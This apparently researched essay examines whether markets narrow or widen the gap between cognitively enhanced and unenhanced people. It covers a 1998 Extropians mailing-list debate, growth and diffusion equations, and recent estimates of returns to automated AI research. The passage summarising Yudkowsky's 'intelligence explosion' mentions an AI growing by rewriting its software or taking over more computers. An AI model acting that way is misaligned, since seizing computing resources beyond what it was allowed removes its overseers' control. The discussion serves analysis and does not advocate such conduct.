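# Do markets narrow or widen the gap between cognitively enhanced and unenhanced people?

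## What were the transhumanists of the 1990s asking?

Cognitive enhancement is any drug, device, software, genetic or public-health measure that raises a person's ability to think, learn or remember. People get enhancements at different times, so a gap can open between those who have them and those who do not. Markets could widen or narrow that gap. Early users might earn more because they think better, spend the money on further enhancement and pull steadily ahead. Or sellers might cut prices to reach the many people who have no enhancements yet, and so close most of the gap.

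In February 1998, members of the Extropians, an internet discussion group, argued in a handful of e-mails over whether markets would narrow or widen the gap between cognitively enhanced and unenhanced people. The messages were informal, but two of the writers described the opposing mechanisms clearly enough to be checked against later evidence.

### The Extropians and their mailing list

The Extropians were transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities well past their present limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The name is a play on entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. More's (1997) information sheet for newcomers, *Extropy Institute information*, lists the magazine's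 topics as smart drugs, life extension, machine intelligence, artificial wombs, electronic money, and how to abolish income tax.

That last item was in keeping with the movement's wider thinking. More also wanted to know how free markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government, and "spontaneous order" was one of the movement's founding principles, though Bostrom records that More later replaced it with "open society". In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, Jim McClellan (1995) described the Extropians as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. So most readers of the 1998 exchange probably tended to trust markets, and a member who doubted that anything would limit inequality could expect disagreement.

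The argument took place on the Extropians e-mail list, which started in 1991 and which anyone could join by sending a one-line message. Bostrom thinks the list may have mattered more than the institute's conferences, since many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, though he concedes that the quality of the movement's e-mail discussions varied a good deal. He remembers Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and the economist Robin Hanson as among the more thoughtful regulars. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announces a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages from some twenty years.

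### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

Much of the list's talk about the future went back to Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, wrote it for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

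Vinge used the term "Singularity" for the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He reasoned that greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter timescale. Eventually, progress would become too fast for people to forecast from past experience. He described the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

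The essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, though it is best known for its predictions about computers. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair would count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, to distinguish it from building separate artificial minds. He believed it was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also thought amplification would be easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He suggested modest projects,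 such as entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments or providing network access that did not tie the user to one place.

If superhuman intelligence comes from enhancing people, it matters a great deal who is enhanced first. In the original text, Vinge reported that a friend who reviewed it informally had warned him that amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) made the remark in his own voice. In both versions he added that competition need not be so deadly in the modern world, where losers copy the winners' tricks and winners draw the losers into their enterprises.

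Two of the symptoms Vinge told readers to watch for also pull in opposite directions. A steadily smaller elite would do the truly productive work, while new ideas would reach everybody faster and faster. When he began writing, radical ideas had seemed to take decades to become familiar. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that his imagination might simply be ageing. He did not try to work out which tendency would be stronger.

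### The exchange of February 1998

On 21 February 1998, a list member who signed as den Otter warned that unless transhumanists organised, they had almost no chance of getting past the Singularity, and only some of the rich and powerful would survive. Paul Hughes (1998) brought the warning to the wider discussion four days later by quoting it in *Singularity or Holocaust?*. Hughes could find no fault in it. He used "holocaust" to mean the possibility that the winners would kill everybody else, and he asked whether anyone saw things differently.

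In *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, Sandberg (1998) first asked what people meant by "singularity". It could mean that growth becomes vertical within a finite time, or that it follows an S-shaped curve, steep for a while and then level at some high ceiling. It could also mean only that nobody can predict anything beyond a certain date, in which case, he wrote, there was nothing to discuss. Setting that last meaning aside left him with a question one can reason about, concerning fast growth among people who start out unequal.

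He argued that such growth would widen the differences between people, and that published research, the spread of technology and gifts from rich to poor would probably not be enough to contain them. He tried to show this with a small set of equations. Philip Witham (1998) replied in the same thread that the market economy was a powerful equalising force, as with the personal computer, because billions of modest buyers have more money in total than any one person who gets ahead. The next day Robin Hanson (1998) objected that ordinary economics could address all of these questions, and urged anyone serious about them to start from economists' existing growth models instead of making up equations. Sandberg agreed, calling himself an amateur in the field.

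Den Otter and Sandberg were worried about different things. Sandberg assumed that people who fell behind would keep improving, only more slowly, while den Otter expected them to get nothing. When another subscriber remarked in August that the poor of today are richer than the royalty of the past, den Otter (1998) replied in *Re: 5,000,000,000 transhumans?* that telephones and cars were a bad guide, since nobody who had gained godlike intelligence would have a rational reason to sell it or give it away. One can reject that prediction and still accept Sandberg's, because the gap between people may keep growing even if everyone gets smarter every year.

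Hanson kept trying to make the discussion more disciplined. He complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in up to 1,500 words each (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). Thirteen accepted. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September, as Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Eight of the comments, including Sandberg's and Hanson's, appear in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*.

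### The terms of the argument

The Extropians mostly had brain implants and smart drugs in mind, but enhancement covers much more. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) count as enhancement any improvement to the systems, inside or outside the head, that a person uses to handle information. Their examples include education, caffeine, software, e-mail, and the rules that keep lead out of paint and tap water.

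Kinds of enhancement differ greatly in strength and breadth. When Bostrom and Roache wrote, biomedical methods typically improved performance on a laboratory test by 10 to 20%. Memory tricks can improve it by more than 1,000%, but only on a narrow task such as memorising a list. A weak drug that helps with everything may therefore be more useful than a strong technique that helps with one thing. Genetic enhancement is still a prospect, but healthy people already take prescription stimulants to concentrate. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* (2026) puts the share of healthy people using enhancers at 2% to 45.6%, depending on the sample, which is too wide a range to establish how common the practice is.

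The returns to enhancement are the benefits that the extra ability brings its user, in wages or anything else the user values. Other people may benefit too, which economists call a spillover. A chemist who thinks more clearly may earn a better salary and also find a medicine that saves strangers. Bostrom and Roache cite experiments based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. People of higher cognitive ability cooperate more often in these experiments, so enhancing one player can benefit the other too. Spillovers can also do harm. If a university has a hundred places and one applicant gets in by taking a drug that raises their exam score, another applicant loses a place.

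Diffusion is the spread of a technology or of knowledge from those who have it to those who do not. It happens through sale, imitation, teaching, publication and theft. How far a product spreads through sale alone depends heavily on two kinds of cost. The fixed cost is what a producer pays once to design and test the product, and the marginal cost is what it takes to make one more copy. If a memory pill costs a billion dollars to develop and ten cents to make, a thousand buyers must each pay about a million dollars for the company to break even, but a billion buyers need pay only $1.10 each. Private tuition is different because each extra pupil takes more of a teacher's time, and a larger market does little to lower the cost of an hour.

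### Two gaps and three outcomes

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a gap is growing, because there are two ways to measure it. The absolute gap is the difference between two people's incomes or abilities, and the relative gap is the ratio between them. Suppose an enhanced person earns 10 units and an unenhanced person earns 1, and some years later they earn 100 and 20. The absolute gap has grown from 9 to 80, while the relative gap has shrunk from 10 to 5.

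Both figures are legitimate measures. The ratio falls whenever the poorer person's income grows by a larger percentage than the richer person's. The difference falls only if the poorer person gains more units of income, which is far harder from a low start. If the person on 10 gets a 10% rise, the person on 1 must double their income to keep the difference at 9. When both incomes grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio stays the same and the difference grows without limit.

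Ability is harder to measure than income. Zero dollars means no money, but the IQ scale has no point that means no ability, so ratios of scores mean very little. A score of 140 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 70. Ratios do make sense for what people do with their ability, such as the work they finish in an hour or the wage they get for it, and most of the useful evidence comes from these measures.

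Over a long period, the gap can change in one of three ways. The first is convergence, in which the difference shrinks towards zero or the ratio moves towards one. One can happen without the other. If incomes of 110 and 100 grow to 1,050 and 1,000, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05 while the difference grows from 10 to 50.

Enhanced people may instead stay ahead, but never by more than a fixed ratio. If their incomes rise by 10% a year and everyone else reaches the same incomes two years later, enhanced people will always earn 1.21 times as much as everyone else, although the difference in money will keep growing.

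The gap may also grow without limit. Sandberg asked whether the equalising forces could keep the differences "finite", but even an exponentially growing difference is finite at any given time. He needed to ask whether the differences have an upper limit. The ratio can have one even if the absolute difference keeps growing without limit.

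## Why might an early gain in ability keep growing?

Sandberg imagined that he had good intelligence amplification equipment and a neighbour who was slightly less bright. He would use the equipment to earn money, spend the money on buying or developing better equipment, and repeat. The neighbour would improve too, but fall further and further behind. Sandberg saw the same pattern among countries. Many poor nations were doing reasonably well in 1998, but they looked almost static beside the rich ones, which could also afford the scientists and engineers to speed up growth even more.

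### What the loop needs

Sandberg's example describes a reinvestment loop in which ability earns money and money buys more ability. The loop can break at several points. Greater ability may not raise earnings, since some people would use a better memory to enjoy novels, and an employer may keep most of what a cleverer employee produces. Money may not buy more ability, for instance if the buyer already has the best implant on the market. Even if both steps work, an upgrade may add too little income to pay for the next one.

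Suppose a $10,000 implant raises a lawyer's income by $2,000 a year, and she saves only this extra income for further upgrades. She can afford a second implant after five years. If each implant costs the same and adds another $2,000, she then saves $4,000 a year and can buy a third after two and a half years, and a fourth twenty months later. Her extra income grows roughly exponentially. But if each new implant adds only half as much income as the one before, the additions are $2,000, $1,000, $500 and so on, and her extra income stays below $4,000 a year however many she buys.

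### Three kinds of growth

The equation y' = a·y^p describes how a person's ability grows if nobody else helps or copies them. Ability, y, is measured by what the person can produce, and y' is how fast it rises. The constant a reflects how much of their earnings the person reinvests and how much ability that money buys. The exponent p reflects how the returns change as ability rises. If earnings are proportional to ability and the next unit of ability always costs the same, p is 1. If the price of the next unit instead rises in proportion to the square root of ability, p falls to 0.5. If doubling a person's ability quadruples their earnings and the price stays constant, p is 2.

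Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, a·y^(p−1). When p is below 1, abler people improve by a smaller percentage, so the ratio between them and everyone else falls. When p equals 1, everyone improves by the same percentage and the ratio stays constant. When p is above 1, abler people improve by a larger percentage and the ratio rises. The table shows what happens to two people who start at 1 and 1.2, with a = 0.1.

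| p | Periods | Started at 1 | Started at 1.2 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.25 | 12.93 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 50 | 148 | 178 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 6 | 25 |

The absolute gap widens in every case, and would for any p above zero, so the value of p mainly determines what happens to the relative gap. At p = 2, the abler person's ability becomes infinite after 8.3 periods and the neighbour's after 10. Real ability cannot become infinite, so some limit must slow its growth before then, but the equation already gives a ratio of 6 by period 8.

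For any given p, the delay between the two people stays the same over time. The neighbour reaches each level of ability about 1.9 periods after the abler person at p = 0.5, 1.8 periods after at p = 1 and 1.7 periods after at p = 2. The gap in ability explodes at p = 2 because the abler person's ability grows so much during those 1.7 periods.

Sandberg used p = 1 in his own equations and included terms for what people pass to each other. His rule of thumb that "exponential change makes differences grow exponentially" is true of the absolute gap. But the neighbour falls behind in relative terms only if p is above 1, or if he has a smaller a, perhaps because he spends more of his income on other things.

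Sandberg also allowed for a technological ceiling. He suggested that the growth rate might fall in proportion to 1/(1 + y) as ability rises, and he expected the differences to shrink again as everybody approached the same limit. But if people exchange nothing, growth under his formula settles at a fixed number of units per period, so nobody reaches a ceiling. For the two people in the table, the ratio of their abilities falls towards 1, while the absolute gap rises from 0.2 to about 0.38 and stays there.

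### Hanson's objections

In September 1998 Hanson argued about the likely shape of this curve with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a list member who believed he could build a superhuman AI himself if he had enough staff. They were discussing machines that improve themselves, but the same question applies to people who pay for their own enhancement, because each improvement may make the next one easier or harder to find.

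Yudkowsky published a simple argument for an explosion in computing power. With human researchers, computer speeds double every two years. Once computers as capable as people do the research, the first doubling still takes two years. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, after which computing power is infinite.

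Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. *Re: AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes Hanson's example of an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which will either fail or make it 10% better. The AI tests ideas faster as it improves. But it starts with the most promising ones, so it has to try more and more ideas before it finds one that works, and each takes more effort to carry out. The example shows that a smarter researcher can get slower results, though it does not settle whether the extra speed or the extra difficulty would have the larger effect.

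Hanson also argued that a one-off rise in ability brings a one-off rise in output. If a company's engineers all become 20% more productive overnight, the company produces 20% more this year and keeps the gain, but it has no reason to expect another 20% next year. To keep growing that way, it would have to keep turning the extra output into better engineers.

As evidence, Hanson cited the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores had risen steadily without accelerating, although each generation could use its greater ability to improve teaching. Computers had likewise made engineers much more capable for decades, but design problems had also become harder, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up.

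Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, added that the rate of improvement in computer hardware had not risen in proportion to the number of people working on it, though he gave no figures and asked the mailing list for some. Damien Sullivan replied on the list the same day that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Moore's law is therefore a fairly good test of whether such feedback speeds up progress, since hardware improved at a steady pace even with some feedback.

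Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Software effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold increase in computing power would add the same fixed amount of effectiveness. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint" to Moore's law, and offered it as a scenario without claiming it was true.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky conceded that the story of ever-shorter doublings was an illustration and not a plausible forecast, but he did not concede the larger point. He argued that Hanson's examples had all petered out because they involved roughly constant intelligence and no real feedback. The Flynn effect improved brains, but brains had not designed brains, and Moore's law improved chips but not the people who designed them.

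Yudkowsky granted that work on any fixed list of ideas probably slows down as Hanson described. But he expected each jump in intelligence to bring a new list, because a more intelligent mind can think of things it could not think of before. If a jump was too small to bring a new list, progress would stop. He compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. The climber goes all the way up unless a rung is out of reach, and then is stuck until somebody helps.

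Yudkowsky concluded from this that any reasonable equation of the form y' = f(y) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". That is too strong, because growth neither stops nor explodes with p = 0.5, and it stays exponential with p = 1. He also proposed an equation in which technology improves at a rate of e to the power of its own level, which reaches infinity in finite time. Hanson answered that even an equation of this kind could take centuries to produce much growth if its constants were small. Likewise, with p = 2, if a is 0.001 instead of 0.1, somebody who starts at 1 has reached only 1.11 after 100 periods. Yudkowsky agreed that his equation was only an analogy and lacked the detail a realistic discussion would need.

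Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to supply some of that detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how large the returns on cognitive reinvestment are, meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better designed. He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to k new ones. A chain reaction keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1, as the lawyer's income gains do when each implant adds half as much as the last.

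Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns rise only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that puts in 100 units of work gets back about 4.6, and reinvesting those barely increases the total return. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. This seems to be true of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially through centuries of reinvestment. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for new factories.

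How fast an early gain grows depends as much on how long each round of improvement takes as on the return from each round. In Fermi's pile, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions, and output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same rate of return would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. New drugs and implants take years to develop and test, so a high return on biomedical enhancement might widen the gap between people slowly, even though the same return would produce very fast growth in software.

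Yudkowsky admitted that his evidence was mixed. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in playing strength, which suggests that gains in ability would taper off. Intel's research effort had also grown exponentially, but the power of its chips doubled faster than its development costs did. The evolution of modern humans from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as the evolution of *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that researchers should model the causes of each.

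He still thought that Moore's law would speed up if the researchers themselves ran on computers, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would hardly need eighteen months to design the next chip. Hanson distrusted theories about quantities nobody had measured, such as the difficulty of the remaining problems, and preferred to extend trends from economic history. Both had a point, since past trends came from a world in which researchers' brains hardly changed, but we cannot infer from this how hard the next discoveries will be.

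### What AI research shows so far

AI research is now the best place to look for an answer, because AI can do some of the research itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the share of research and development at the AI company Anthropic done by AI with at most broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, without more hardware.

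Economists measure the returns to research effort with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles the output of the automated researchers, which is just enough to keep progress at its present rate. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. r equals the earlier exponent p if y stands for all the research done so far, after allowing for duplicated effort.

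Chan and colleagues rely mainly on historical estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's rate within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues add that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start this acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close.

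Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets a lower figure. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given computer can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both are above 1.

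Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns mainly from how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen. Combining this with three estimates from model training, he put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an r of 1.07. This means each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the growth.

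Capability seems less likely to be the obstacle. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and estimates the capability returns at 3.45.

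These figures are very uncertain. The 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and in 49% of them both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from the past. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome. The other estimates he collects have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

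The relative gap depends heavily on where r falls in this range. If two laboratories run the loop separately with a at 0.1, and one starts 20% ahead in accumulated research, its lead shrinks to about 10% after 50 periods when r is 0.83. When r is 1.07, the lead grows to about 33% over the same 50 periods, which is modest given that both laboratories' accumulated research has grown several hundredfold. When r is 1.9, the leader has almost six times as much accumulated research as its rival by the ninth period.

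Some constraints are also missing from r. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that laboratories need to train models and run experiments. Chan and colleagues think a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but say nobody yet knows whether they must. They also list other obstacles, including shortages of training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that last three months or more.

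The sceptical paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites rising spending and shrinking test gains as evidence of diminishing returns. Annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence because the test has a maximum score. A model that already gets 90% of the answers right cannot gain another 16 points, however much it improves.

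### A loop that ran on people

None of these estimates applies directly to Sandberg's neighbours. A laboratory can use a better model to help develop the next one almost at once, while a person has to earn the money, wait for a better product and learn to use it. The closest thing to a real trial with people is the work of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. Hanson brought it up in a 2008 online debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

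In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools to make itself more capable, then use those tools to build better ones. He led a skilled group that did this for years, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought that if any small group could have become far more capable than everyone else by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

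Yudkowsky attributed the failure partly to the speed at which a team can use what it produces to produce more. Hanson thought that a few brilliant insights would never be enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, someone who wants to keep getting ahead has to rely on many other people, who can use the improvements too.

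## Can shared knowledge keep the differences bounded?

Other people can read what an enhanced person publishes, copy what they build and learn from what they sell. So in his post of 26 February 1998, Sandberg added sharing to the reinvestment loop, with one equation that covers any number of people. He doubted that sharing could contain the differences. In this model, he was right about the absolute gap unless sharing is expensive, but the relative gap behaves quite differently.

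### An equation for growth with sharing

Sandberg imagined N players, who could be people, companies or countries. Player n has a level Y_n, which might stand for ability, technology or wealth, and Y_n' is how fast that level rises:

Y_n' = k·Y_n + l·(ΣY_i − N·m·Y_n)

Each player grows at rate k through their own efforts. This is the reinvestment loop with p = 1, where everyone improves by the same percentage. ΣY_i is the sum of everyone's levels. In each period, every player gains l units for each unit in that sum, so l is the rate of diffusion. A player gives up m units for each unit that someone else receives from them. Giving away money costs the giver exactly what the recipient gains, so m is 1. Someone who posts a discovery on the internet gives up almost nothing, so m is close to 0.

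Collecting the terms in Y_n gives

Y_n' = (k − lmN)·Y_n + l·ΣY_i

The last term is the same for every player, so it disappears if we subtract one player's equation from another's:

(Y_i − Y_j)' = (k − lmN)·(Y_i − Y_j)

The difference between any two players therefore grows exponentially if k is larger than lmN, and shrinks if k is smaller. Sandberg concluded that when sharing takes little from the sharer, the differences grow however much the leaders help. To close the gap, he wrote, "you need to slow down yourself". Sharing that takes nothing from the sharer gives everybody the same amount. If one person has 10 units and another has 1, and both receive 5 more, they are still 9 apart. Sharing narrows the gap only by taking more from players who have more to share.

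Just before deriving this result, Sandberg mistakenly wrote that if m is zero, the differences remain but do not grow. By his equation, they grow at rate k and would stay constant only if k were also zero. The mistake does not affect his conclusion, which he based on the equation.

Sandberg thought the trends were mostly unfavourable. The cost of sharing was falling in an information society, growth was already fairly fast, and diffusion had not been strong enough in the past to reduce the differences. He found some hope in increasing the number of players, N, because this would average out the differences and the support from everyone else would dominate.

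That hope depends on l staying the same as more players join, which is hard to believe. If l is 0.01, k is 0.05 and sharing is free, a world of a thousand players would grow more than 20,000-fold each period. Real people know many of the same things, so each newcomer adds less than the one before. If l falls in proportion to 1/N, lN stays constant and the number of players makes no difference.

### The same equation gives a shrinking ratio

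Sandberg analysed only the absolute gap, but his equation also determines the relative gap. Summing it over all N players shows that the total grows at rate k + lN(1 − m). Each difference between players grows at rate k − lmN, which is lower by lN. So every difference shrinks relative to the total at rate lN, regardless of the cost of sharing. The ratios between players all move towards 1, even when the absolute gaps grow exponentially.

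The table shows two players after 50 periods, when they start at 10 and 1 and k = 0.05. Where there is sharing, l = 0.01.

| Sharing | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 12 | 110 | 10 |
| Free (m = 0) | 237 | 127 | 110 | 1.9 |
| Costs the giver what the recipient gains (m = 1) | 87 | 47 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Costs the giver three times as much (m = 3) | 11.8 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

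Free sharing leaves the absolute gap the same as it would be without sharing, but the follower ends up with about ten times as much as they otherwise would, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1.9. If the giver loses units by sharing, the ratio is the same and the difference is smaller, because both players end up with less. The difference falls below its starting value of 9 only if the giver loses more than 2.5 units for each unit the recipient gains. At a loss of 3 units, the leader gains less than two units in 50 periods, and few people on either side would prefer that to free sharing.

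So Sandberg was right that cheap sharing does not close the absolute gap, but this is a weak reason to worry about it. The gap would matter if it did harm in itself, for instance if the leader could use a surplus of 110 units to buy up land or political influence. If we care about how well the follower lives, or how many times richer the leader is, free sharing is a large improvement.

It is also the kind of sharing that leaders are most likely to keep up. If m is 0, no player ever loses by sharing. If m is 1, sharing is a pure transfer from players above the average to players below it, so every leader loses by taking part. Sandberg expected such leaders to break off contact, since they would lose nothing by doing so but would lose something in a fight. He put the break-even point where m·Y_n equals the total, but by his equation, it is N times lower.

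Even so, the ratio can take a long time to fall. With free sharing, the two players in the table need about 142 periods to reach a ratio of 1.1. By then the difference between them is about 10,900 units.

### If the leader also grows faster

So far both players have had the same k. An enhanced person might well have a higher one, perhaps because they choose better investments or save more of their income. Suppose the leader grows at k + d by their own efforts and the follower at k. For two players, the ratio r then changes according to

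r' = d·r − l·(r² − 1)

The leader's extra growth raises the ratio and sharing lowers it. As r rises, the effect of sharing increases faster, so the two effects eventually balance. The ratio settles at

r = [d/l + √((d/l)² + 4)]/2

If l is 0.01 and d is 0.05, the ratio settles at about 5.2, whether the leader starts ten times ahead or level. When d is much larger than l, the formula is close to d/l, so a leader whose extra growth is twenty times the diffusion rate ends up about twenty times ahead. The cost of sharing doesn't affect this ratio either.

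At a ratio of 5.2, the follower's own efforts add 5% a period and sharing adds another 6.2%, because the total is large compared with what the follower already has. The leader's own efforts add 10%, but sharing adds only 1.2%. Both therefore grow by 11.2% a period, so the ratio stays at 5.2 and the leader stays ahead permanently. The absolute gap also grows by 11.2% a period, without limit.

This limit on the ratio holds only if d stays fixed. If p is above 1, a leader's percentage growth rate rises with their level. Each gain then increases d, so the ratio at which the two effects would balance keeps rising.

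With p = 2 and free sharing, the ratio r rises whenever the leader's growth rate, a·Y, exceeds l·(1 + r). Suppose two people start at 1.2 and 1, with a = 0.1 and a generous diffusion rate of l = 0.1. The leader's growth rate starts at 12%, below the threshold of 22%, so the ratio falls at first. Once the leader's ability has risen to a little over 2, their growth rate passes the threshold and the ratio rises from then on. Faster diffusion postpones this turning point, but to prevent it, the diffusion rate would have to keep rising along with the leader's growth rate.

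Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this reasoning to countries once AI can do all human work. Output could then pay for more machine workers, which would produce more output, so bigger economies would grow faster. Without trade or copying, the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. The essay considers four objections and treats copying as the strongest. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from learning its technology, which means holding l close to zero in the 1998 equation. That would be difficult because rivals can train models on the answers of any AI they can buy access to, and can take apart chips and robots.

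### The models Hanson had in mind

In his reply of 27 February, Hanson called Sandberg's approach "just making up functional forms". A functional form is the general shape of an equation, such as one in which everyone gains the same amount from sharing. Hanson directed readers to the section on economic growth and productivity in the *Journal of Economic Literature* but named no particular model. He admitted that he had not yet learned the field properly and wished some Extropian would do so first.

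*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews many such models, including two by Hanson. One of the simplest, X' = g·X^φ, applies the equation y' = a·y^p to the stock of knowledge. But most of the models describe the growth of a whole economy or population, so they cannot show what happens to the gap between two people.

Nelson and Phelps published a standard model of that gap in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), 32 years before Hanson wrote. They wanted to explain how education affects the spread of technology. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers took up productive innovations sooner, because these farmers could understand the farm journals and judge which new methods were promising. A less educated farmer was often wise to wait until a friend had made money from a new method.

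Nelson and Phelps distinguished the technology in use, A, from the frontier, T, which is the level technology would reach if every new technique spread instantly. They assumed that T grows at a constant rate, g. In their simpler model, people adopt each technique a fixed number of years after its invention, and more education shortens the delay. The technology in use then grows as fast as the frontier but stays behind it by a constant ratio.

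They were not satisfied with this model, because it seemed unreasonable that the delay should not depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. In their other model, users close a fixed share of the remaining gap each year:

A' = Φ(h)·(T − A)

Here h is the level of education, and Φ(h) is the share of the gap that people with that education close in a year. If A is far below T, it grows faster than T and catches up. As the gap narrows, A slows down until it grows at exactly g. At that point the gap, as a share of the technology in use, is

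(T − A)/A = g/Φ(h)

If the frontier grows by 2% a year and users close 4% of the gap each year, the frontier settles at 1.5 times the level in use. A fixed delay of 20 years gives almost the same ratio, but the two models differ widely if growth speeds up. If the frontier grows by 20% a year, it settles at about 55 times the level in use under the fixed delay, but only 6 times if users keep closing 4% of the gap each year. In the 4% model, the delay itself shrinks from about 20 years to 9, because the rewards for catching up are so much greater. Whether delays really shrink in this way therefore matters a lot to anyone who expects a Singularity.

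In both models, the benefits of education also increase with the speed of technical progress, and disappear if technology stops improving, since there is nothing new to learn. Cognitive enhancement would probably act like education here, raising Φ(h) as well as a person's present output. In a period of fast change, someone without enhancement would then produce less today and take longer to learn new methods. But cheap help with learning would be unusually valuable to them at such a time.

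Hanson's complaint was fair as a point of method, but the equation he criticized shares the main feature of this standard model, which is that people who are further behind gain more from others relative to what they already have. Economists still use this idea. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes a nearly identical equation for a country that imports AI because it lacks the capacity or will to build its own.

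### When followers cannot catch up

Both models may be too optimistic about people who are very far behind. In each, the percentage growth a follower gets from the leader rises without limit as the follower falls further back. But someone who cannot do arithmetic gains little from a new theorem, however much they have left to learn.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared two versions of the Nelson–Phelps model to see how much this matters. They wrote A_i for the productivity of a follower country and A_m for that of the leader. In the version they call exponential, the follower's growth rate is

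A_i'/A_i = g_i + c·(A_m/A_i − 1)

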